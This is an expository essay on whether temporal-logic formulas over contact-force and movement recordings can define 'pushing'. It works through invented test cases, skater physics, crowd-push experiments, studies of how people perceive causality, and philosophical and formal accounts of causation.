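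The score depends on the scale. If we divide the force in newtons by 100 and leave the distance in metres, the best start is still at 0.2 seconds, but its margins become 0.6 for force and 0.29 for distance. The score is now 0.29, determined by distance instead of force. So a higher score means only that the verdict would hold under larger errors on the chosen scale, not that the event was more of a push.

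Extra force does not always raise the score. If someone shoves a braced person who moves only 1 cm, the distance margin is (0.01 − 0.1)/0.1 = −0.9. This is the smaller margin, which sets the score, so the score stays at −0.9 no matter how hard the shove is.

Scoring a recording while it is still running can also hide later violations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must stay below a speed of 10. Once the car has reached 15, the score stays at −5 even after the car slows down, and a second, smaller violation does not change it. Similarly, one strong push can hide every weaker push after it from the push formula's score. Zhang and colleagues propose monitors that also report whether each moment contributes to the verdict. They call this "causation", but it concerns which readings determine the verdict, not what made anybody move.

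### Eight test cases

The recordings below are invented, but their forces and distances are plausible. The second column shows whether a rule against pushing people should presumably count each case as a push, and it includes a shove that fails to move anybody. The force is always the one that the hands or arm exert on the person. The distance is the largest that the formula can use, and it is negative if the person moves against the force.

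| Case | Should it count? | Longest time at 30 N or more | Distance moved in one second | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shove from behind | yes | 0.5 s | 0.39 m | push |
| Shove against a braced person | yes | 0.6 s | 0.01 m | no push: **miss** |
| Pat on the back | no | 0.05 s | 0 m | no push |
| Hug | no | 2.5 s | 0.12 m | push: **false alarm** |
| Leaning on someone | no | 20 s | 0.01 m | no push |
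| Catching a faller and standing them up | no | 1.0 s | 0.30 m | push: **false alarm** |
| Person walks into a stationary arm | no | 0.25 s | −0.05 m | no push |
| Shoving a door into someone | yes | 0 s | 0.40 m | no push: **miss** |

The hug is a false alarm for the same reason that Goldschmidt and Zwarts's definition counted a hand hooked behind someone's neck as pushing. The hands press into the back and the body moves in the direction of the force, but a pressure mat under the hands can't detect that the person hugging is standing in front of the person being hugged.

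Catching a falling person produces a false positive because a match to the formula can start at any moment. During the catch, the person is still moving toward the hands, against the force. The hands then stop the fall and press the person back upright, and this second part meets every condition in the formula.

Someone who walks into a stationary arm feels a force against their direction of travel. They stop without moving 10 cm in the direction of the force, so the formula correctly does not classify the contact as a push. It would classify the contact as a push if they stumbled back a step.

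The door case differs from the others because the hands never touch the person. The force on the door can be as large as in any shove, but the recording contains only the force between the hands and the person, which is zero.

### One repair and what it costs

The miss against the braced person comes from the distance condition, so the obvious repair is to remove it. On its own, this would also count leaning as pushing. But leaning and hugging usually last longer than a shove, so a time limit can exclude them:

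$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\Big(F \le 5\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,0.3]}\big(\Box_{[0,0.2]}(F \ge 30)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,1.5]}(F \le 5)\big)\Big)$$

The force starts at 5 N or less. Within 0.3 seconds, it begins a stretch of at least 0.2 seconds at 30 N or more. It returns to 5 N or less within 1.5 seconds of the start of that stretch. If the force didn't have to start at 5 N or less, the end of a long hug would count as a short push.

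The table below adds the guard from the previous section, who walks a person to the exit with a hand on their back. The original formula counts this as a push because the force is steady and the person moves.

| Case | Length of contact | Original formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shove from behind | 0.7 s | correct | correct |
| Shove against a braced person | 0.8 s | miss | correct |
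| Pat on the back | 0.1 s | correct | correct |
| Hug | 3 s | false alarm | correct |
| Leaning on someone | 20 s | correct | correct |
| Catching a faller and standing them up | 1.2 s | false alarm | false alarm |
| Person walks into a stationary arm | 0.4 s | correct | **false alarm** |
| Shoving a door into someone | no contact | miss | miss |
| Guard walks someone to the exit | 8 s | correct | **miss** |

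The repair fixes two cases and breaks two others, so both formulas get four of the nine wrong. That count means little, since a different choice of cases would change it, but the new errors follow directly from the repair. Removing the distance condition means the formula no longer accounts for which way the person moved, so it counts an arm that stops a walker as pushing them. The added time limit makes it miss every long push.

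The time limit also conflicts with how some laboratories use the word "push". In *The effect of foot posture on capacity to apply free moments*, subjects pushed with one arm against a line that could not stretch. They increased the force gradually to their maximum and held it for two seconds. The paper calls these "static forward pushes", but the repaired formula would exclude them because the force lasts too long and rises too slowly.

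Joining the two formulas with "or" would include the guard's case again, but it would also wrongly include both the hug and the stationary arm.

### Which errors survive any choice of threshold

Better thresholds can remove some of the errors. Lowering the minimum duration from 0.2 to 0.08 seconds would include the simulated robot pushes and still exclude all the strikes that Adamec and colleagues analysed. In the original formula, a minimum distance of 15 cm would exclude the hug in the table, but also a shove that moves someone 12 cm. How these cases are classified depends on where the thresholds are set, and a robustness score close to zero indicates which recordings are affected.

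Software can also learn the boundaries between categories from recorded examples. Maldonado, Bozcuoğlu and Zetzsche (2020), in *Multimodal Contact Detection using Auditory and Force Features for Reliable Object Placing*, point out that a fixed force threshold is hard to choose for a household robot because the objects it handles differ in weight and shape. They recorded a robot placing a glass on a table 60 times and trained a classifier on the frequencies in the force and torque signals and the sound of the impact. It detected contact with 99.94 percent accuracy. The force and torque features were similar when the glass touched the table and when the arm began to lift it again, but the sound distinguished the two.

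Contact force and approach speed are the same whether a hand moves at half a metre per second into a person standing still or the person walks at that speed into a still hand, provided the bodies respond in the same way. A formula that uses only these two signals cannot distinguish the cases, but one that also uses each body's speed relative to the ground can.

Detecting a push through a door also requires an additional signal. Any positive threshold on the force of the hands on the person misses this case, because the hands touch only the door. A threshold of zero would count people who walk 10 cm without anyone touching them. A sensor on the far side of the door would detect the push, but it would also wrongly count a gust of wind that slams the door with the same force and moves the person just as far.

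Catching a faller is harder to exclude. The original push formula contains no "not" and sets only lower limits, so a recording that counts as a push would still count if the force or distance were greater. Take a gentle shove that peaks at 60 N and moves someone 15 cm. If the hands that catch a faller press harder at every moment than the shove did, and the faller then moves further, any thresholds that count the shove as a push also count the catch. An upper limit on force would exclude the catch, but also every hard shove. A longer recording that includes the fall can separate the two cases, as in the rescue on the platform, but the formula then has to use more than the contact and the movement that follows it.

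Leaning is difficult for a similar reason. A man can lean on a braced stranger with 80 N for a second and then straighten up, or he can push the stranger with 80 N for a second and fail to move him. The force and distance signals can be identical, so no formula over them can separate the two. Muscles may still behave differently in the two cases. To test whether measurements can distinguish pushing from holding, Schaefer and Bittmann arranged 20 people in pairs and had one partner push while the other held against the push. The contact force alone can't show which partner is pushing, because the two exert equal and opposite forces on each other.

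## Can recorded forces show who pushed whom?

The partners in Schaefer and Bittmann's study exert equal and opposite forces on each other, as any two touching bodies do under Newton's third law. A pressure mat between a man's hands and a stranger's back therefore records both forces as one series of numbers, which would be the same if the stranger were pushing backward against the man. The formulas so far avoid this problem because their writers had already decided who was being pushed. Identifying that person from a recording requires additional signals.

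### Two skaters

Anna weighs 60 kg and Ben 80 kg. They stand still on the ice, facing each other with their palms together, and each presses on the other with 120 N for half a second. Each receives an impulse of 60 N·s, so Anna glides backward at 60/60 = 1.0 metres per second and Ben at 60/80 = 0.75 metres per second. These figures are the same whether Anna straightened her arms, Ben straightened his, or both did. The lighter skater always moves away faster, so the difference in speed doesn't show who pushed whom.

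While their palms are touching, Anna moves back 25 cm and Ben almost 19 cm. If we treat the rest of their bodies as rigid, their arms must have extended by about 44 cm in total. A motion-capture suit can record whose arms extended, and in this example that identifies the pusher.

However, limb movement can be misleading without a record of the force. If Ben grips Anna's wrists and glides backward, her arms straighten because he is pulling them, and the force on her hands would be a pull. In a stage fight, an actor's arms can straighten with almost no force on the hands.

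### Torque and work at the joints

Joint torque is the turning effect that muscles, tendons and ligaments together exert at a joint, measured in newton-metres (Nm). It can be calculated from the force on the hand and the mass and movement of each part of the arm. If the arm's mass is small enough to ignore, the elbow torque is the force on the hand multiplied by the distance between the elbow and the line along which the force acts. With 60 N on each palm and each elbow 20 cm from that line, the torque at each elbow is 12 Nm.

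Torque alone does not identify the pusher. If Ben holds his bent arms rigid while Anna straightens hers, he also needs torque at his elbows to keep his arms from folding. But only Anna's elbows turn, and they turn in the direction of the torque.

The work done at a joint combines the two signals. If $\tau$ is the torque and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the turning speeds of the two body parts that meet at the joint, the work in joules (J) is:

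$$W_{\text{joint}} = \int \tau\,(\omega_1 - \omega_2)\,dt$$

The work done at a joint is positive if the joint turns with the torque and supplies energy, negative if it turns against the torque and absorbs energy, and zero if it doesn't turn. For a light arm, the total work at its joints equals the force on the hand times the distance the arm lengthens. Anna glides away with 30 J of kinetic energy and Ben with 22.5 J, so the joints must have supplied 52.5 J in total. The table shows four ways they could have done this, all with the same contact force and final speeds.

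| What happens | Anna's arms lengthen by | Ben's arms lengthen by | Work at Anna's joints | Work at Ben's joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna pushes, Ben holds firm | 43.75 cm | 0 cm | 52.5 J | 0 J |
| Ben pushes, Anna holds firm | 0 cm | 43.75 cm | 0 J | 52.5 J |
| Both push | 30 cm | 13.75 cm | 36 J | 16.5 J |
| Anna pushes, Ben's arms give way | 48.75 cm | −5 cm | 58.5 J | −6 J |

When both skaters push, each does a share of the joint work, and a rule that requires a single pusher would need a way to choose between them.

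### Why the observer's own motion matters

The work done on each body doesn't show who pushed, though it is simpler to use because it requires no data about joints. It is the force on the body multiplied by the distance the body moves in the direction of the force. Someone standing on the ice would calculate that Anna does 22.5 J of work on Ben and he does 30 J on her, regardless of which of them straightened their arms.

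These figures also depend on how the observer is moving. A third skater glides past at 1 metre per second in the direction in which Ben is about to move. Relative to her, Ben starts out moving backward at 1 metre per second and slows to 0.25, so he loses 37.5 J. Anna speeds up from 1 to 2 metres per second and gains 90 J. The force and its duration are unchanged, but the third skater covers 50 cm during the push, and this changes how far each body moves relative to her. For an observer moving at speed $V$ in Ben's direction, with $J$ as the impulse:

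$$W'_{\text{Ben}} = W_{\text{Ben}} - JV, \qquad W'_{\text{Anna}} = W_{\text{Anna}} + JV$$

The two changes cancel, so every observer gets a total of 52.5 J. The work at each skater's joints is also the same for all of them, because it depends on how the forearm turns relative to the upper arm, and an observer's steady motion adds the same velocity to both.

### Energy from other sources

Measuring joint work only during the contact can still miss a push. If Anna skates into Ben at 2 metres per second with her arms locked, her joints supply no energy while the two are touching. Her 120 J of kinetic energy came from her legs during earlier strides, so the recording has to include those strides to show whose effort brought the two together. Their relative speed cannot show this, because an observer gliding beside Anna sees Ben approaching her. But even with the earlier strides included, the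 calculation still identifies Anna as the pusher if Ben steps into her path while she is gliding.

Gravity can supply the energy too. If a 75 kg man keeps his body stiff and topples from the ankles onto a stranger, a 3 cm drop in his centre of mass releases about 22 J, enough to set a person of the same weight moving at nearly 0.8 metres per second. His joints do almost no work, whether he leans on purpose or a jolt throws him off balance. If two people push against each other and neither moves, their joints do no work, however hard they push.

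Positive joint work is therefore not necessary for pushing. It isn't sufficient either, because in the rescue the man's joints supply the energy that gets the stranger upright, but he doesn't push the stranger. Joint work is more useful for identifying the pusher when we already know that somebody pushed.

### A shoves B, who hits C

The stumble on the platform belongs to a wider group of cases in which A shoves B, and B hits C. Suppose that A delivers 90 Ns to B, B's hands deliver 60 Ns to C, and B then comes to rest. If $J_{\text{ground}}$ is the forward impulse that B's feet receive from the ground, B's momentum has to balance:

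$$J_{AB} + J_{\text{ground}} = J_{BC} + m_B v_B$$

Since B's final speed $v_B$ is zero, $J_{\text{ground}}$ is −30 Ns, so B's feet passed 30 Ns to the ground. B could have shoved C deliberately while braking with the feet, so the fact that C received less impulse than B did doesn't show that B only passed on part of A's push.

A larger impulse on C would not prove that B shoved, either, because someone who topples forward gains forward momentum from the ground. If a 75 kg person's centre of mass is a metre above the ground and 10 cm in front of the point of support, it accelerates forward at about 1 metre per second squared. Over half a second, this adds about 37 Ns of momentum. Feldmann and Adrian suggest treating pushed people as inverted pendulums, which topple in this way, instead of as dominoes. In a simple domino model, only the spacing determines how a push spreads, but in their experiments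 the strength of the push also mattered.

The work at B's arm joints is a better indicator. If B presses on C with an average of 150 N while B's arms shorten by 10 cm, the arms absorb 15 J, and the energy that reaches C comes from A's push or from B's fall. If B's arms lengthen by 10 cm instead, they supply 15 J, though B may only have been trying not to fall.

Timing can sometimes exclude a deliberate response. Feldmann and colleagues cite reaction times of 0.18 to 0.3 seconds for young adults. If B's hands press on C sooner than this after A first touches B, B cannot have decided to push C in response. In one trial they describe, the second person began to move 0.35 seconds after the first, so the first person had enough time to react. When people were already touching at the start, the delay was sometimes too short to measure. A short delay still doesn't prove that B was passive, because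 B could already have decided to shove C before A arrived.

Feldmann and colleagues describe separating a received push from a passed-on one as very challenging, because it requires distinguishing passive from active movement. To do this, they measure how far the person's centre of mass, with its position adjusted for its speed, lies behind or in front of the toes, and use this to find the moment when the person is least stable. They classify the person as receiving the push until that moment and recovering from it afterwards, though they acknowledge that the push may continue to affect the person during recovery. They also saw in the videos that some people grabbed the person in front instead of pushing them forward, so contact alone doesn't show that a push was passed on.

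Even a complete account of the energy does not show who pushed C. Under Goldschmidt and Zwarts's definition, which requires contact, only B could have pushed C. But if shoving a door into someone counts as pushing that person, A pushed C, at least when B was as passive as a door.

### How much the people in the middle contribute

In Feldmann and Adrian's experiment, how far a push travelled along a row of five volunteers depended partly on how closely they stood. Feldmann and Adrian analysed 97 pushes, 42 with open space in front of the row and 55 with a wall there. Weaker pushes didn't always reach the front when there were gaps between the volunteers, but when the volunteers stood as close together as possible, all five moved forward at every impulse tested.

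The volunteers' arms also made a difference. Feldmann and Adrian fitted two equations for the speed at which the push travelled along the row, where $J$ is the impulse at the punching bag in newton-seconds:

$$v_{\text{arms up}} = 0.012\,J + 1.933 \qquad\qquad v_{\text{arms down}} = 0.012\,J + 1.130$$

For a push of 80 Ns, these give speeds of 2.9 and 2.1 metres per second. Volunteers with raised arms were already touching the person in front, so they passed the push on sooner. Their posture before the push affected how fast it travelled, even if they added no effort of their own.

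Only eight people took part in the pushes that Feldmann and Adrian analysed, and spacing had no detectable effect on how fast pushes travelled along the rows of five. But in a larger experiment with rows of 20, Feldmann and colleagues found that pushes travelled faster through tightly spaced people. On average, pushes also slowed down along the row, which they interpret as damping. A few sped up, which they think differences in people's reactions could explain. The experiment had no force sensors between participants, so it cannot show who added or absorbed energy.

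The larger experiment also tested whether expecting a push matters. In some trials, the experimenters announced the push. In others, it came after a random wait during which participants recited the alphabet backward. Announcing the push made no significant difference to its speed or how far it travelled. Neither measurement would therefore help to establish whether someone in the row was ready for the push, let alone whether they passed it on intentionally.

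The people in the row may also affect the impulse at the punching bag. Feldmann and Adrian tentatively suggest that resistance explains why the impulse varies with spacing. This fits the trials without a wall, in which the tightest spacing often produced the largest impulses. The pattern reversed in the trials with a wall, which resistance alone doesn't explain. Feldmann and Adrian suggest, also tentatively, that the experimenter may have pushed less hard near the wall to avoid injuring anyone. If resistance does matter, a fixed threshold on impulse could count a push against a braced person but miss an equally strenuous one against someone who gives way.

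A pressure sensor on the wall recorded much larger impulses than the one on the bag, but this doesn't show that the row amplified the push. Feldmann and Adrian warn against comparing the two because the sensors had different resolutions and sensitivities, and the front person's contact with the wall could last several seconds, far longer than the push.

### Which object looks like the pusher

People who watch a collision usually have a clear impression of which object acted on the other, even though the two objects exert equal forces on each other. The psychologist Albert Michotte studied this in the 1940s with a black square that moves toward a stationary red one. On contact, the black square stops and the red one moves off at the same speed. Observers say that the black square launched the red one or gave it a push. If the black square keeps moving and the two travel on together, the black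 square seems to push or carry the red one. White (2025) points out in *Michotte’s research on perceptual impressions of causality* that it would be equally true to say the red square makes the black one stop, but observers don't mention this.

Michotte was often the only observer in his experiments, or one of three. White repeated and extended 14 of them with 100 students. In one experiment, 50 students watched films in which a black square and a red square met and then moved on together, either immediately or after a pause of up to 0.2 seconds. With no pause, the students gave an average rating of 8.3 to the statement that the black square pushed or carried the red one, and 3.0 to the statement that the red square pulled the black one. With pauses of 0.05 seconds or more, the two ratings no longer differed significantly, although the squares moved together in the same way in every film.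 White could not tell whether each student saw both a push and a pull, or whether some students saw a push and others saw a pull.

The object that moves first doesn't always look like the pusher. In White's experiments (*Visual impressions of pushing and pulling*, 2012), a moving object hit a stationary one, and both moved back the way the first had come. When the second object soon stopped, observers saw it as having pushed the first one away, although it had not moved until the first one touched it. White thinks people match such films to memories of their own actions, such as kicking away a ball that has rolled against their foot.

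The way two objects separate can also reverse their apparent roles. Hwang, Ju and Kim (2026), in *Adaptation-Induced Reversal of Causal Agent–Patient Relationships in Visual Separation Events*, showed participants films of a line that lengthens with a disc at its end until the disc comes away. If the line speeds up before the separation, it looks like a stick pushing the disc. If it slows down, the disc seems to pull an elastic band. After watching one kind of film, participants more often judged ambiguous films to be the other kind. Hwang and colleagues take this aftereffect as evidence that people perceive the roles directly instead of inferring them afterwards.

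In all these experiments, the movement during or after the contact varied. Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2015), in *Causal agency and the perception of force*, kept that movement the same and changed only what happened before the contact. In the standard film, ball X hits a stationary ball Y, stops, and sends Y off. In the other film, Y first moves up into X's path by itself and stays there for 0.3 seconds before the same collision. This resembles Ben stepping in front of Anna.

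In one experiment, 336 people online chose the better description for films of two balls, "X launched Y" or "Y stopped X". Only 10 percent chose "Y stopped X" for the standard film, but 30 percent did when Y had moved into X's way. They then rated how much force each ball exerted on the other, from 0 to 100. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the films. Even the people who said Y stopped X gave X a higher average force rating, 56 compared with 44 for Y. An earlier experiment with 934 people also found that Y's movement changed the choice of roles but not the force ratings.

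So people assign the roles partly from what happened before the contact, and their impression of the forces doesn't determine who they think acted. That impression is also wrong, since the two forces are equal. These results are a problem for the view that people sort actions by perceived force, if that view is also meant to explain how they identify the pusher. The evidence is limited because the experiments used balls instead of people, and participants chose between "launched" and "stopped" instead of judging pushes. Mayrhofer and Waldmann also excluded about 41 percent of the people who took part in the smaller experiment, many for failing a simple logic question.

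In *The Causal and Force Perception and Their Perceived Asymmetries in Flight Collisions* (Wang, Chen and Yan, 2020), participants attributed more causal influence and more force to an object when it was an aeroplane. To reproduce this effect, a formula would need to include what the objects are, not only their movements before and after contact.

### Why the joints produced the torque

Even a recording of every force, movement and joint torque in both skaters would not settle whether Anna's elbows straightened because she decided to push Ben away, because a loud noise startled her, or because electrodes on her upper arms made the muscles contract. If someone behind her had driven her arms forward, as in the legal example of a person whose hand somebody else moves, the recording would show an outside force on her arms. With the electrodes, the torque still comes from her own muscles. If the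 current produced the same torque at every moment as a deliberate push, no formula using only the mechanical signals could distinguish the two.

Recording the signals in Anna's nerves might separate them, but a definition that used those signals would no longer rely on contact forces and movement alone. The definition would also have to distinguish between different reasons for the same deliberate movement. For example, Anna may have pushed Ben because he asked her to, so that he could practise gliding backward.

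## When does contact count as the cause of someone's movement?

In the sense of "push" that requires movement, the contact has to be what moved the person. When Anna pushes Ben on the ice, her push moves him, whatever her reason, because nothing else gives him any momentum. But someone standing on a railway platform can also move by pushing against the ground with their feet, so a recording of hands on their back followed by a step doesn't show whether the hands caused the step.

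### Where the momentum came from

A man presses on a stranger's back with 50 N for 0.2 seconds, an impulse of 10 Ns. The stranger weighs 70 kg and was standing still. A second later the stranger is walking forward at 1.0 metres per second, with a momentum of 70 Ns. If we ignore air resistance, all of this momentum came from the man's hands or from the ground:

$$J_{\text{hands}} + J_{\text{feet}} = mv \qquad\qquad 10 + 60 = 70 \text{ Ns}$$

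Of the 70 N·s, 60 came through the stranger's own feet, yet the event still meets the force and distance conditions of the earlier push formula.

The push was probably too weak to force a step. The average stepping threshold that Emmens and colleagues measured comes to about 15 N·s for a 70 kg adult. The stranger may have felt the hands and decided to walk on, or may have been about to leave anyway.

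The table shows invented figures for six cases, all with the same 70 kg person.

| What happens | Impulse from hands | Impulse from feet | Final speed | Would the person have moved without the contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push on a skater | 70 Ns | 0 Ns | 1.0 m/s | no |
| Shove while the feet resist | 90 Ns | −20 Ns | 1.0 m/s | no |
| Shove, then one step to recover balance | 20 Ns | −20 Ns | 0 m/s | no |
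| Nudge, after which the person decides to walk on | 10 Ns | 60 Ns | 1.0 m/s | no |
| Nudge as the person sets off anyway | 10 Ns | 60 Ns | 1.0 m/s | yes |
| Shove as the person sets off anyway | 60 Ns | 10 Ns | 1.0 m/s | yes |

The hands' share of the momentum does not reliably show whether they caused the movement. The hands supplied the same share in both nudges, but only one nudge made a difference. In the last case, the hands supplied most of the momentum, but the person would have reached the same speed without them. The person who recovers their balance stops one step further on, so there is no final momentum to divide, even though the shove clearly moved them.

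A person who gains much of their momentum through their feet hasn't necessarily chosen to move, because a toppling body also gains momentum from the ground.

Experiments on partnered walking show that a small force can have a large effect. In *Low-force human–human hand interactions induce gait changes through sensorimotor engagement*, people's step length, step frequency and speed changed in response to hand forces that were too small to change them mechanically. The study suggests that walkers used the direction of the force as a cue to speed up or slow down. *Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals* compares the forces in a partnered stepping task to the 5 to 15 N involved in shaving or brushing one's hair.

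In these cases the contact changed how one partner moved, but few people would say that the other pushed them along. So moving someone by pushing requires more than that they would not have moved without the contact. Otherwise, a tap on the shoulder that reminds someone to board a train would also count as moving them by pushing.

### Changes that happen "of themselves"

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a similar condition into the concept of an act. In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), he describes acting as interfering with the course of nature. Someone can open a door only if it is closed and would not open "of itself", meaning independently of anyone's action. If a spring pulls a door open whenever it closes, there is no such act as opening that door. He gives a matching condition for acts that keep things unchanged, such as holding a door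 shut.

The condition gives the right result in some cases. If a man rests his hands on the back of a stranger standing on a moving walkway, he doesn't move them forward, because the walkway would have carried them anyway.

Other people's actions are harder to account for. Von Wright considers a person who dies of a stroke just as somebody shoots at them. The shooter has not killed them. But if two people shoot at once and either shot would have been fatal, he thinks each of them killed the victim, because "of itself" refers only to natural changes. By the same reasoning, if two people shove a stranger at once and either shove would have been enough, each of them moved the stranger.

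A stranger who was about to walk off is an agent too, so the walk would not have happened "of itself". If the man's shove was also strong enough to move them, von Wright's reasoning suggests both that he moved them and that they walked. The shove would not count as the cause under a test based only on whether they would have moved without it, since they would have.

Lucas (2006), in *Von Wright's Action Revisited*, puts the idea into a formula with three parts: what is true now, what is true after the agent acts, and what would have been true if the agent had not acted. If $p$ means "the stranger is a step further forward", then bringing about $p$ is:

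$$Bp \;=\; \mathrm{Ac}(\neg p,\; p,\; \neg p)$$

Evaluating the formula in a situation $i$ requires two further situations: $a(i)$, which follows if the agent acts, and $n(i)$, which follows if "nature" is left alone. A recording of the push captures $i$ and $a(i)$ but not $n(i)$. Lucas's basic system has only one agent, so to apply it to the platform example, we have to decide whether the stranger's own plans count as part of nature.

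Von Wright also distinguishes the result of an act from its consequences. The result is the change that the act must produce to count as that act. For example, a person has opened a window only if the window ends up open. If the room then cools down, the cooling is a consequence caused by the act. But we can also describe the person as cooling the room. That is a different act, with the cooler room as its result, though the muscle contractions and limb movements may be the same. Von Wright says that whether a change is a result or a consequence depends partly on the agent's intention.

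The two senses of "push" differ in what counts as the result and what counts as a consequence. In the pressing sense, the result is that a force acts on the stranger, and any movement is a consequence. In the moving sense, the movement is the result, so only this sense needs a causal condition. If the stranger then drops a phone, that is a consequence of pushing them, but it would be the result of another act, knocking the phone out of their hand.

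### Is "he pushed it" a causal claim?

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré doubted that people think of pushing in causal terms. In *Causation in the Law*, they treat "He pushed it", "He broke it" and "He bent it" as simpler than causal statements. These verbs describe someone directly manipulating an object, and the basic thought is just "He did it". People use causal language for less direct cases, such as a fire caused by somebody's carelessness, and understand these cases by analogy with the direct ones.

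Even if Hart and Honoré are right, the definition of pushing may still include a causal condition. Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, points out that their claim may concern only how people talk, so every push could still involve causation even if nobody mentions it. Steward grants that "push" doesn't mean "cause to push", whereas "break" perhaps means "cause to break". But a successful push usually makes something move, and then we can say that the person pushing caused it to move.

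Steward then defends the view that to act is to cause something, provided that the cause is the agent and not an event inside the agent. One objection to the causal view is that if raising an arm is an event that causes the arm to rise, it presumably takes place inside the body, so nobody can see anyone raise an arm. Steward compares this with a printer. Events inside the machine help to cause the page to come out, but the whole printer prints the page, and anyone looking at it can see this. In the same way, when someone raises an arm, the whole person causes the arm to rise.

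Another objection is that causal analysis never ends. If every act consists of an earlier act and its effect, that earlier act must also consist of an act and its effect, and so on. Steward replies that this regress arises only if the cause must be an event. When the agent is the cause, there is no earlier act to analyse.

This view conflicts with Hart and Honoré's belief that every causal claim depends on some generalisation, since no general law connects a particular man with a particular stranger's step. Steward thinks generalisations matter when we ask, for example, which factors cause cancer, but not when we hear a knock and ask who is at the door.

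She keeps part of Hart and Honoré's distinction. The best way to keep a bar from bending is to stop the person bending it. If someone is trying to start a fire, others can also throw water on it or smother it with a blanket. Direct manipulation, such as bending a bar, is harder to interfere with, which may be why it seems like simply doing something. By this standard, pushing a person is less direct than pushing a crate, because the person can brace, step aside or walk on.

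Hart and Honoré's account is more helpful with the nudge. They say that another person's intervention can prevent us from saying that the first person's action simply caused the harm. If we extend this to the stranger's own choice, a shove that forces the stranger to take a recovery step counts as moving them by pushing, but a nudge that leads them to decide to walk on does not. The extension fits ordinary usage, but to apply it we need to know whether the stranger chose to step.

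### Two robots with the same recording

Suppose two 70 kg humanoid robots are identical except for their programs. One is programmed to walk when somebody touches it, and the other to walk at noon. At noon, someone touches each robot with an impulse of 10 N·s. Both set off at the same moment and in the same way, each gaining 60 N·s of momentum through its feet.

| Program | Touched at noon | Not touched | Did the touch cause the walking? |
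|---|---|---|---|
| Walk when touched | walks | stands still | yes |
| Walk at noon | walks | walks | no |

The recordings of force and movement are the same for both robots, so by the identical-recordings test, no formula that uses only those recordings can define "the touch caused the walking".

Computer scientists classify causation differently from ordinary conditions on recordings. A trace property is a condition that each recording meets or fails by itself, such as "the force stays above 30 N for 0.2 seconds". A hyperproperty is a condition that we can check only by comparing several possible recordings of a system. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) states that counterfactual causality is a hyperproperty, because it depends on what happens in other possible runs of the system.

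Their definition starts from one actual recording $w$, on which a possible cause $C$ and an effect $E$ both occur. Let $S$ be the set of all recordings that the system could produce. The central condition is:

$$\forall w' \in S:\;\; w' \not\models C \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, w'' \in S:\;\; w'' \preceq_w w' \;\wedge\; w'' \not\models E$$

Contact counts as the cause of an effect only if, for every possible recording $w'$ without the cause, some recording $w''$ lacks the effect and is at least as similar to the actual recording as $w'$ is. Similarity depends only on the inputs. For the robots, the input is the touch and the effect is walking. The first robot stands still if nobody touches it, so the condition holds. The second robot walks in every possible recording, so the condition fails.

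The cause must also be the narrowest property that passes. This rules out "somebody touched the robot or shouted at it" as the cause when nobody shouted.

A defender of physical definitions has a good reply. Suppose we fix one system and know how it works. The recordings on which contact was the cause then form a definite set:

$$K_S = \{\, w \in S : \text{contact caused the movement on } w \text{ in system } S \,\}$$

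Any set of recordings is a trace property, so for a given system $S$, the set $K_S$ of recordings in which contact caused the movement is one too. If a robot walks only when somebody touches it, the recordings in $K_S$ are those that satisfy the STL formula for "a touch, then walking". But if a robot walks at noon, $K_S$ is empty, and the same formula is wrong every time a recording satisfies it. The reply therefore works for a single known system, but its formula does not carry over to another. A definition of pushing has to cover people whose "programs" differ and are unknown.

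The defender could ask for a recording that includes everything going on inside each robot, including its program. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the missing run would then follow from the recording. But this recording would contain far more than contact forces and movement.

Knowing how the system works isn't always enough to identify a cause either. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) describes an auction in which the price falls until somebody bids. A bidder who can't see the other bids may lose in two runs that look identical to them, even though they needed to bid one step earlier to win the first and two steps earlier to win the second. They know all the rules of the auction but not what caused their loss. Similarly, someone who records only the hands and the back may not be able to tell what caused the person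 to move.

It is also harder to say whether a nudge caused someone to walk if the same nudge in the same circumstances sometimes doesn't have that effect. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) points out that under one version of the definition, something counts as a cause only if the effect occurs in every run with the same inputs as the actual one. Under that version, a nudge that only made someone likely to walk did not cause the walk.

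### What to change and what to hold fixed

"Without the contact" can mean several things when force varies continuously. Suppose the proposed cause is a force of at least 30 N. A recording with a force of 29 N lacks that cause, but so does one with 29.9 N, which is more similar to the original, and there is always a closer one. The condition above still works because it does not refer to a single closest recording. However, if 29.9 N would also have moved the stranger, "a force of at least 30 N" does not count as a cause. If similarity means closeness in force, the cause has to be a force of at least the level needed to move this particular person.

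*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an input has to change before the outcome does. An earlier method could only remove an input or leave it in place, so it would treat a 16 Ns push and a 60 Ns push alike if removing either would have prevented a step. If the person steps at 15 Ns, the 16 Ns push would have needed to be just over 1 Ns weaker for the person not to step, and the 60 Ns push just over 45 Ns weaker.

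The simple test of what would have happened otherwise also fails when one cause acts before another can. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not the cause. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's remedy is to hold some of the actual facts fixed, such as the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as the cause. Likewise, if a man shoves a stranger just before someone else would have done so, we can hold fixed that the second person did not touch the stranger and ask what would have happened without the first shove.

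Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, develop a related test for quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature in a reactor. They remove the cause and the actions it preempted, then check whether the outcome still follows. They note that very little work on causation deals with continuous change, the kind that matters for pushing.

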